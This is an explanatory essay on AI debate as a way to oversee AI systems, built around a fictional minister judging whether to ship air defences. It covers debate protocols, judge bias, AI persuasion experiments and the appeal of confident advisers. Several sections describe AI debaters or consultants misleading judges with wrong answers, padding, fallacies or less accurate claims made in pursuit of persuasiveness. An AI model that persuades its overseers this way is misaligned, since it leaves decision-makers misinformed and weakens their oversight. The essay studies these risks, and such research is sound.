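# How judges of AI debates on security and foreign policy are persuaded, and how loyalties and prior commitments bias them

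## What does a judge of an AI debate on a strategic question have to decide?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. A supervisor who cannot work out an answer alone may still be able to tell which of two opponents has the better argument, much as a juror without medical training can follow two doctors who contradict each other.

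Most experiments on AI debate use questions with a ground truth, meaning an independently established correct answer, such as what happened in a short story or who committed the crime in a puzzle. Strategic questions concern what a state should do, or how another state will act, in matters of security or foreign policy, and their answers are seldom known when someone must decide. The judges may also have a party loyalty, a settled view of the rival state or a policy of their own to defend.

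In a fictional case, state A is considering whether to send long-range air defences to state B, whose rival, state C, has been moving troops towards the border. A's government has one AI system argue for the shipment and another argue against it, and asks a minister to judge. The minister has to decide whether C will attack B within a year if A sends the defences, and whether A should send them.

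### How a debate runs

In the 2018 proposal, both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. Neither system has to take a particular side, so both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that well-trained debaters would both try to tell the truth because the truth would win.

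Experimenters have since changed that last feature. They assign the sides, so that one debater argues for a wrong answer every time and the judge always has a mistake to avoid. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran their debates like this:

1. The experimenters choose a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters can read the story. The judge cannot.
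2. Each debater receives one of the answers to defend.
3. In each of three rounds both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, having read everything from the earlier rounds. They support their own answer and attack the other. A software tool marks every quotation that matches the story, and the judge's instructions are to trust only those.
4. The judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. Human judges also state how confident they are.

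In an interactive version, the judge may question the debaters after each round. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, instead had the debaters take turns giving an opening on the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, and barred new evidence from the rebuttal. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept the simultaneous rounds but first asked each judge which answer seemed right and how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without such a measure, researchers can't tell whether a judge who ends up with the correct answer learned it from the debate or already held it.

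*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before a judge from multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question in rounds and settle it by majority vote. In multi-agent debate, the models persuade one another, and no outside judge chooses between two advocates.

Experimenters compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the opponent makes any difference. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an assigned answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. Khan and colleagues gave the consultant three rounds of up to 300 words, matching the two debaters' combined allowance, so that the judge would not read more in one condition than in the other. Because the judge does not know whether the consultant's answer is right, Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy with the consultant arguing for the right answer and again for the wrong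 one, as did *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Consultancy imitates an adviser whom nobody contradicts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

In consultancy, one system would argue for the shipment and answer questions from the minister in state A, who would have to think of the objections himself. Debate adds a second system that has a strong incentive to raise them.

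### Why lies should lose

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two systems recommend a holiday, one in Alaska and the other in Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to understand each objection when it is raised, but does not need to know anything about passports beforehand. A debater who can foresee a fatal objection also has no reason to give an answer that invites it. A short exchange between strong opponents can therefore stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments, most of which the judge never sees.

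In their mathematical version, a debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers lie below a limit so large that no judge could count them. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two figures is false too, and her opponent, Bob, picks a false one. Alice then divides that half in the same way, Bob again picks a false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. In complexity theory, a judge who can perform only quick calculations could, with perfect play on both sides, settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to challenge the answer, the same judge could settle only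 problems in the class NP, whose solutions a judge can check quickly once someone supplies them. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and say that experiments must show whether people can fill the judge's role.

Both illustrations end in something the judge can verify, but a strategic debate may not. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. C's intentions are similarly hidden, at least until C acts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists as an open question whether the central claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

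Forecasts raise two more problems, both acknowledged in the 2018 paper. First, an argument may combine many weak pieces of evidence, so refuting one piece weakens the argument very little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, which would expose overstatement, but they add that people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Second, when events have a random element, a dishonest debater can assemble a story in which every step is plausible but the ending is very unlikely. Suppose the debater against the shipment predicts unrest in C, then a diversionary military exercise, a border clash, a strike by B's new batteries, and finally an invasion. If each of the five steps has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 17%, yet an opponent who attacks any single step will find it defensible. Irving and colleagues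 left open how a debate should handle such cases.

### Why so much rests on the judge

Debaters learn to say whatever wins the verdict, so their arguments depend on the judge's habits. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. Training teaches debaters to do more of whatever the judge rewards, which means pointing out a bias if the judge then gives it up, or confirming it if the judge enjoys that. Irving and Askell's intuition was that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens those of judges below it, but they did not know which side people fall on.

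One concern already raised in the 2018 paper is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion agrees with what one already thinks. A debater may open with a falsehood that the judge believes. The opponent's reply may then depend on premises that both AI systems accept but the judge rejects, and the debate may be too short to establish them.

Recent experiments suggest that debate can help people judge correctly, but that rhetoric can also sway them. In Carro and colleagues' study, the share of human judges with the correct answer rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no gain. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of their detective debates with devices such as jargon, padding and fallacies. The verdicts of 369 people shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, which argued for the true culprit in only some of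 the debates.

Both teams could measure this because they knew the answers. Irving and Askell pointed out that debate would be most useful where no other source of truth exists, but in those cases nobody can tell whether it worked. They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. That is a sensible way to begin, but the results apply to the minister's problem only if skill in judging carries over from one kind of question to another, which Irving and Askell listed as an open question.

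### What anyone could check in the air-defence case

The minister's question sounds like one question. It contains several, and they differ in whether evidence could ever settle them.

| Part of the question | In the air-defence case | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | How many trained crews B has; how much fuel C has moved to the border | Inspection or satellite images; for some secrets, only the archives decades later |
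| Forecast if A sends the air defences | The chance that C attacks within a year | What C does, provided that A sends them |
| Forecast if A does not send them | The chance that C attacks within a year | What C does, provided that A does not send them |
| Value judgment | How much cost and danger A should accept for B's sake | No observation |

Debate is most promising on questions of fact. If the system arguing for the shipment claims that B can operate the batteries at once, its opponent can point to a nine-month training course, and the minister can phone someone who knows.

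Each forecast is conditional on a policy, and A can try only one policy. Suppose the minister puts the chance of an attack at 40% without the shipment and 25% with it. If A sends the air defences, events will provide some evidence about the 25% and none about the 40%. But the decision depends on the difference, the 15 percentage points of risk that the shipment is supposed to remove, which nobody can observe. If C doesn't attack, the record will fit both the supporters' claim that the shipment deterred C and the opponents' claim that C never meant to attack. If C does attack, the record will fit both the opponents' claim that the shipment provoked the attack and the supporters' claim that it was coming anyway.

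Past cases give a judge limited help. States tend to arm neighbours they think are in danger, so countries that receive weapons may be attacked more often than countries that do not, even if the weapons make attacks less likely. A debater who cites this comparison accurately can still mislead the judge about whether weapons deter.

The value judgment enters when the minister turns forecasts into a choice. In the simplest version, A should send the air defences if

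(p₀ − p₁) × L > K

where p₀ is the chance of an attack without the shipment, p₁ the chance with it, L the harm that A attaches to an attack on B, and K the cost of sending the batteries, including the loss of protection for A's own cities. (The formula ignores, among other things, that air defences would also reduce the damage if an attack came.) Two ministers who agree on 40% and 25% may still disagree about the shipment, because one of them cares more about B. No debate could show either of them to be mistaken in the way that a debate can correct an error about training times.

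A verdict of "send" or "do not send" combines all these judgments, so a reluctant minister can justify refusing in different ways. He can say openly that the shipment's drawbacks are too great, or he can persuade himself that it would not deter C and so refuse without having to argue about values. No one can show that he is wrong about deterrence, because no one will ever observe p₀ − p₁.

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, regard these difficulties as built into foreign policy. States keep their preferences partly private and deliberately misrepresent them. No one can observe what would have happened under a different policy. Governments pursue security, legitimacy, trade and their own survival in office at the same time, so what counts as success is partly political. If they are right, better intelligence would shrink the uncertain part of the minister's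 question but not remove it.

### Prior belief and motivated reasoning

A judge who ends a debate with much the same opinion he started with may be suspected of bias, sometimes rightly. The suspicion is justified if he favored the conclusion he wanted, but not if he relied on what he already had good reason to believe, and an outside observer can find it hard to tell which he did.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome and not only by how strong it is. The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion whatever it may be, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular one. Both affect reasoning. Accuracy goals lead people to the methods and beliefs that they consider most appropriate,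 and directional goals lead them to those most likely to yield the answer they want. (Her definition of motivated reasoning covers both kinds. The narrower and now common sense, which the definition above follows, covers only directional goals.)

Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that if they cannot find one they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Their search is biased because they recall the facts and rules that help their case, and they feel objective because they do not notice that they have recalled only some of what they know. An AI debate hands the judge a competent case for each side. The minister no longer has to construct a justification for the answer he prefers, because one of the systems has written it for him, but he also has a rebuttal in front of him that he would not have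 produced alone. Kunda's account does not settle whether the justification or the rebuttal matters more, and it probably varies with how much the judge wants the answer.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives a benchmark for the honest case. With one extra term it can represent the biased case too:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^w

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. The prior odds are what the judge believed before the debate, and the posterior odds are what he believes after it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. The exponent w is the weight the judge gives the evidence. He follows Bayes' rule exactly if w = 1 and ignores the evidence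 if w = 0.

Suppose two ministers are judging how likely C is to attack if A sends the air defences. The worried minister starts at 70% and the calm one at 30%. They read the same debate, which favours "no attack" by 2 to 1 and so halves the odds of an attack. With w = 1, the worried minister goes from odds of 2.33 to 1.17, or about 54%, and the calm minister goes from 0.43 to 0.21, or about 18%. Both have updated correctly on the evidence, but the gap between them has only narrowed from 40 points to 36, because they began with different knowledge or assumptions. More evidence would bring them closer. After five independent debates of the same strength and direction, they would be at about 7% and 1%.

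The worried minister may have a reason to dislike the result, perhaps because he has told parliament that an attack is coming. If he gives the unwelcome evidence a weight of w = 0.25, he ends near 66% instead of 54%. The difference looks small from outside, and he can truthfully say that he has moved in the direction of the evidence. But it builds up over repeated debates. After the five that would bring an unbiased judge from 70% to 7%, he would still be at about 50%.

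A low weight does not prove motivated reasoning either. The minister may think that AI debaters are unreliable, or he may have heard the argument before. A post at Cultural Cognition, *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, makes this second point against studies that treat stubbornness as proof of bias. People who have already met the arguments on a controversial subject may give a repetition no weight, and people with strong priors may credit new evidence and still keep their position, with less conviction. A better sign of motivated reasoning is a weight that changes with the direction of the evidence. Suppose the worried minister reads two debates, one favouring "attack" by 2 to 1 and the other favouring "no attack" by 2 to 1. If he gives both the same weight, whether 1 or 0.25, they cancel and he ends where he began, at 70%. If he gives full weight to the welcome debate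 and a quarter to the unwelcome one, he ends at about 80%, more certain than before even though the evidence as a whole supports neither side.

Uneven weighting can also have different causes. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* distinguishes several kinds of information processing by what determines the likelihood ratio a person assigns to new evidence. A Bayesian determines it using criteria that lead towards the truth. In confirmation bias it depends on the person's existing factual belief, and in politically motivated reasoning on their political predispositions. A minister who discounts a report because it contradicts his own forecast shows confirmation bias. If he discounts it because his party opposes the shipment, he is engaging in politically motivated reasoning, which he could do without having made a forecast. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, since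 party members tend to share forecasts as well as loyalties.

In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) measured each term of Bayes' rule in an experiment that tested ordinary people on political facts. They changed their beliefs by about 73% as much as the rule required. When information agreed with what they already believed, their learning was statistically indistinguishable from the ideal, so the shortfall came mainly from information that contradicted them. Hill called them cautious Bayesians with a modest bias. If we read his figure as a w of 0.73, the worried minister would end near 58%, much closer to the unbiased 54% than to 66%. But Hill asked about facts that had answers, and there is more room for bias when someone with a public position to protect makes a forecast that no one can check.

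### Scoring a judge

When outcomes become known, two measures show how good a judge's probabilities were. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. For a well-calibrated judge, about nine in ten of the claims given a 90% probability are true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

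One case reveals very little about a judge on either measure. Suppose that A sends the air defences and C does not attack. The worried minister's honest forecast of 54% gets a Brier score of 0.29, and his biased forecast of 66% gets a worse score of 0.44. If C does attack, the biased forecast gets the better score, 0.11 against 0.21, but only by luck. Better use of evidence tends to produce better scores only over many forecasts, and a minister may judge just a handful of such questions in a career. A judge's record on strategic questions will also always be incomplete, because neither measure can assess the value judgment or the forecast for the policy that A did not choose.

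### What governments already do with language models

The minister is fictional, but officials do consult AI systems on such matters. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter reported in July 2025 that national-security users in the United States had begun using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and that the government was using them to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. They describe how a staff officer at the US military's European Command might give a model data on recent Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. Although nobody has assigned the model a side, this arrangement is closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody argues against the model and the officer has to raise any doubts.

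Public research has hardly tested such uses. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records, nearly all of them papers, from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 that evaluated AI in the conduct of foreign policy. Five dealt with real-world statecraft, and the other seven used stand-ins, mostly strategy games such as *Diplomacy*. They screened titles and abstracts of public work, so their count would miss any classified evaluations held by governments or their suppliers. The tests that exist tend not to measure whether the advice was right. Elbaum and Panter ran a simulated crisis among eight states, all played by one small model, and found that an instruction to reflect on de-escalation cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76. This supports their view, at least on escalation, that calls to restrict such models are premature. But they acknowledge that the simulation could not score whether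 a state achieved its aims.

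## How far can a language model move people's views on policy?

Most experiments on AI persuasion have members of the public talk with a single language model, as the staff officer in Elbaum and Panter's example would. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this a harder test by comparing AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and two other universities, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

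### AI against expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several large language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and participants did not know which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference in final ratings between that persuader's participants and the control group.

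All ten stances concerned British policy. Most were domestic, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, but one was on the strategic question of whether the UK should back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up some territory to Russia.

Hackenburg and colleagues found talented amateurs by running a tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, then inviting roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the stances they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

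| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's lead over each group was statistically significant. In the first two experiments, even the most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below AI's average.

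Eight hours of coaching did not clearly make the returning debaters more persuasive. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's views, and look up what the AI would have written at any moment. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

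In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. People who talked with the AI gave 17.2 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that AI wins these contests but calls the set-ups contrived, and doubts that gifts of a few pence reveal much about larger ones. Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability, including mass propaganda, building relationships and capturing attention, lies somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional, mainly because its visible effects look smaller than the experiments would suggest.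 This estimate is compatible with AI being better than professionals at a quarter-hour conversation. The objection that the set-ups are contrived also has less force for AI debate than for election campaigns, because a debate judge, much like the participants, has agreed to sit down and consider arguments on a set question, while a campaign has to reach people who are busy with something else.

Some features of the chat interface favoured AI. Participants could not paste text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, so even a debater with a well-researched brief had to type out every point during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that a stranger's success may not carry over to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts, and ministers tend to hear from advisers they know.

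When the team surveyed participants again in September 2026, about four to ten months after their conversations, much of the change had faded, whether the persuader was a human or an AI, and there was no detectable effect on donations. This fading does little to protect a judge who gives a verdict straight after reading, when the effect is largest.

### Why AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead to how much information it delivered. In the first experiment, the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second, the team limited AI to messages of about 51 words, sent after about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

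The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as much. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

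That figure comes from comparing a small number of group averages, though, and the account leaves one result unexplained. The coached debaters added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, so they must have finished with between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 claims and did no better. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters had some other strength that a count of claims misses.

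The idea that information drives AI persuasion came from a larger study the year before, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that work for human campaigners did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's own views.

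Giving the models personal information about their listeners added only 0.43 points on average. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different further training. Persuasiveness again tended to rise with the number of claims, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

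*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, complicates this picture. The AI was much less persuasive when it was told not to use evidence or reasoned counterargument. Asking it to be as brief as possible while remaining persuasive roughly halved the length of its replies but did not detectably weaken their effect. One possible explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that a conspiracy theory rests on a few claims that a few good facts can undermine, while support for a policy rests on many considerations, each of which can move a little.

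The results suggest that an AI adviser could influence the minister in the air-defence case without knowing anything about his character. It could give him thirty relevant facts in a quarter of an hour, more than he could check in that time.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also checked whether the models' claims were true. They used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the share was lower where the models were most persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell similarly, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

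Training for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. The team built a reward model, a second AI system that learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and the reward model picked one. Among the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

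Lying did not itself seem to help. The team told one model to use fabricated information, which produced more inaccurate claims but no significant gain in persuasion. Nor were inaccurate claims more persuasive than accurate ones once the analysis allowed for the total number of claims. The falsehoods look like a by-product of the effort to supply more facts. That is some comfort, because a debater could give up its false claims without losing influence, provided that it had enough true ones to replace them. It also means that a listener receives no warning, since the false claims arrive among true ones and persuade about as well. (How far a confident manner makes wrong arguments more persuasive is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

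The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy does not always hold. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. But debate training, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, also rewards whatever persuades the judge. It should therefore create the same pressure towards dense and less accurate argument, unless the opponent exposes enough of the errors that making them hurts a debater's chances of winning.

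### Defence and foreign policy

The experiments that include security questions give little reason to think that people's views on them are immune to AI persuasion. In the 2026 study, AI outperformed human persuaders on each of the ten stances, including the one on the Ukrainian peace deal, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and every difference was statistically significant. The 2025 study drew many of its issues from 15 main areas, one of which was foreign policy and another national security and defence, but its headline figures combine all the issues.

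*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, measured whether people signed real petitions on subjects that included nuclear disarmament. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was especially effective at changing opinions, but it had no such advantage in getting people to sign, and a conversation's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. A minister who hears thirty facts might therefore agree more strongly that B deserves help and still not send the air defences.

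In a smaller study, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed the American defence budget with chatbots that framed the issue in terms of particular values. Moderates seemed more open to persuasion, and some people with more extreme views became entrenched. The researchers based this partly on sorting participants' written explanations into themes, and several of the resulting groups were very small, so the finding is only a lead for further work.

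These studies measured support for a policy, a signature or a preferred level of spending. A person who comes to favour the Ukrainian peace deal may have changed a forecast, perhaps about whether Russia would attack again, or may care less about the territory than before. A rating from 0 to 100 cannot distinguish between these changes or show whether the participant's judgment improved. Since no stance had a ground truth, a ten-point shift might be an error or a reasonable response to new information.

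### When an opponent answers

A one-sided conversation resembles consultancy much more than debate. In the 2026 study, every persuader argued for the stance as written, and the elite debaters had picked the stances they thought easiest to defend, so the results do not show whether AI could have moved people as far in the other direction. The 2025 study is more informative here because it balanced liberal and conservative positions. A technique that works for both kinds of position should be available to both debaters, and much of its effect might cancel out in a debate.

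A rough calculation shows what could be left. Suppose that each side's influence grows by a fixed amount whenever its number of claims doubles, and that the two influences simply subtract:

net shift = b × log₂(n₁ / n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of claims made by the two sides, and b is the gain from doubling one side's claims. If claims explain the whole 4.2-point difference between unrestricted AI (37 claims) and restricted AI (12 claims), then b is about 2.6 points. Two debaters with 20 claims each would leave the judge's view unchanged. A debater with 20 claims against an opponent with 10 would gain 2.6 points, far less than the roughly 13 points AI gained in the first experiment, where it had no opponent.

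Equal word limits would keep the ratio close to one. Khan and colleagues gave each debater 150 words a round, so neither could write much more than the other, although one could still fit more claims into the same space. However, the formula leaves out rebuttal, the main reason for having a debate, which lets an opponent remove claims as well as add them. Whether that favours the truth depends partly on how much space a rebuttal takes. If a debater makes ten claims in a round and four are false, roughly the rate for GPT-4o at its most persuasive, the opponent has 150 words to refute those four and make its own case, so it will probably leave some of them unanswered.

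The debate experiments described earlier suggest that opposing arguments do not simply cancel out. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges moved towards the correct answer after a debate but gained nothing from consultancy. If the two sides had offset each other, the debate would have brought no gain either. Liu and colleagues, however, swayed verdicts with rewriting that included padding. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to showing that the side with more material wins, but the evidence is weak because the rewriting also added jargon and fallacies. None of the experiments discussed here ran a direct test, which would vary only the number of claims on each side, keep their quality equal and have people judge the result.

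In experiments with AI models as judges, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared a single persuader, called a consultant, with two opposing debaters on disputed claims about Covid and the climate. Judges became more accurate when the consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Debate produced smaller gains and losses, as one would expect if each side's influence partly offsets the other's. The offsetting was imperfect, since GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first.

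One side may also have an advantage even when both follow the same rules. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) had models choose a side of a question and then argue both sides before an AI judge. They were more persuasive on the side they had chosen. If state A's government used two copies of one model as debaters, and that model leaned against arms shipments, the minister would hear a slightly better case against the shipment for reasons unrelated to B or C.

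Debate judges know that each system is trying to win, a defence that most participants in the persuasion studies lacked. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a notice disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent and practices reduced the chatbot's effect on opinions about British policy by 6.8 points, compared with a notice that disclosed only that it was an AI. The simpler notice made almost no difference. *Just the Facts* found no detectable effect from telling people that the AI would try to persuade them, but its estimate was uncertain enough to include a reduction of about six points, so the two results may be closer than they look. If warnings work as well as the first study suggests, the shifts measured in one-sided conversations overstate how far a debater could move a judge who knows the debater was assigned its side.

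Warned judges might discount both debaters equally, in which case the warning would make them less likely to accept a correct argument as well as a false one. The reduction in the transparency experiment did not depend on people's prior views of the policy, which fits a general discount better than a selective one.

In the 2025 study, models were also more persuasive in conversation than the same models were in a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A judge who only reads a finished transcript is more like someone who reads the message than someone who has the conversation. A judge who could question the debaters could probe weak points, but would also be in the kind of conversation that makes these models more persuasive.

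### Judges with opinions and knowledge of their own

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether any of 14 participant characteristics changed AI's lead over human persuaders, and two clearly did. The first was the participant's prior attitude. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the stance and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Part of the difference may arise because someone who already rates a stance at 85 cannot move up very far. Still, the result counts against the idea that people who disagree cannot be persuaded. In the 2025 study, too, the most persuasive combinations of model and method moved people by 15.9 points overall and moved those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

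In a debate, one system always argues against the judge's leaning, and this evidence suggests that it can move the judge's view more than the other system can. A supervisor would want this when the judge starts out wrong, but the same openness can produce a harmful reversal, in which the judge changes a correct initial answer to a wrong one. Attitude scores cannot show whether corrections or harmful reversals are more common.

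The second characteristic was knowledge of the issue. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points, about three-quarters as large, among those at the 75th. These figures do not show how far knowledgeable people moved in total, since well-informed participants might have resisted both kinds of persuader or neither.

Extrapolating the fall from 7.0 to 5.4 to get a small figure for an expert would be a mistake. Someone at the 75th percentile of a public sample is still a member of the public, and a defence official who has worked on C's army for twenty years is well outside that range. If AI persuades by supplying information, there is reason to expect more resistance from him, because he would already know many of the thirty facts, and those should not move him further. He would also recognise that some of the others were false.

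But few officials are expert in every part of a strategic question. A specialist on C's army may know little about B's politics or the maintenance of air-defence radars, and a debater free to choose its material can draw on those subjects. The specialist would then be in much the same position as the participants in these experiments.

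## Do confident and fluent arguments persuade even when they are wrong?

An official who knows too little about radars to check a claim about their maintenance can still tell how confident the debater sounds. Confidence is one of the few signals available to him, and listeners commonly take it as a sign of knowledge until they see a confident speaker make mistakes. On strategic questions, those mistakes may come to light too late to help, or never.

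### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, reported in its announcement of the research that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

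The students thought the more confident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, thought he had made more correct calls. Price and Stone attributed this to a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

Trusting confident speakers is a reasonable default, since people who know a subject tend to be surer about it. But the link can be weak, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility*, and many professional advisers profit when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is right. An AI debater trained to win also benefits from being believed whether or not it is right, and its main reason to match its confidence to its accuracy is the risk that its opponent will expose an error.

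Some listeners are warier of confidence than others. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people inclined to reflect saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but not when the situation itself seemed certain. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The two findings may be compatible, since enjoying thought and pausing to reflect are different traits, but they are a poor basis for assuming that an intelligent minister is immune to an adviser's overconfidence.

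### What happens when errors become visible

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when a confident person turns out to be wrong. As Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain, and in half the versions got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half. Students believed the confident witness more when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more when there was one.

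In another experiment, which resembled a debate, a confident witness and an uncertain one gave 103 participants conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants found the confident witness more credible at first. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible. In later work with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well a speaker's confidence matches his accuracy.

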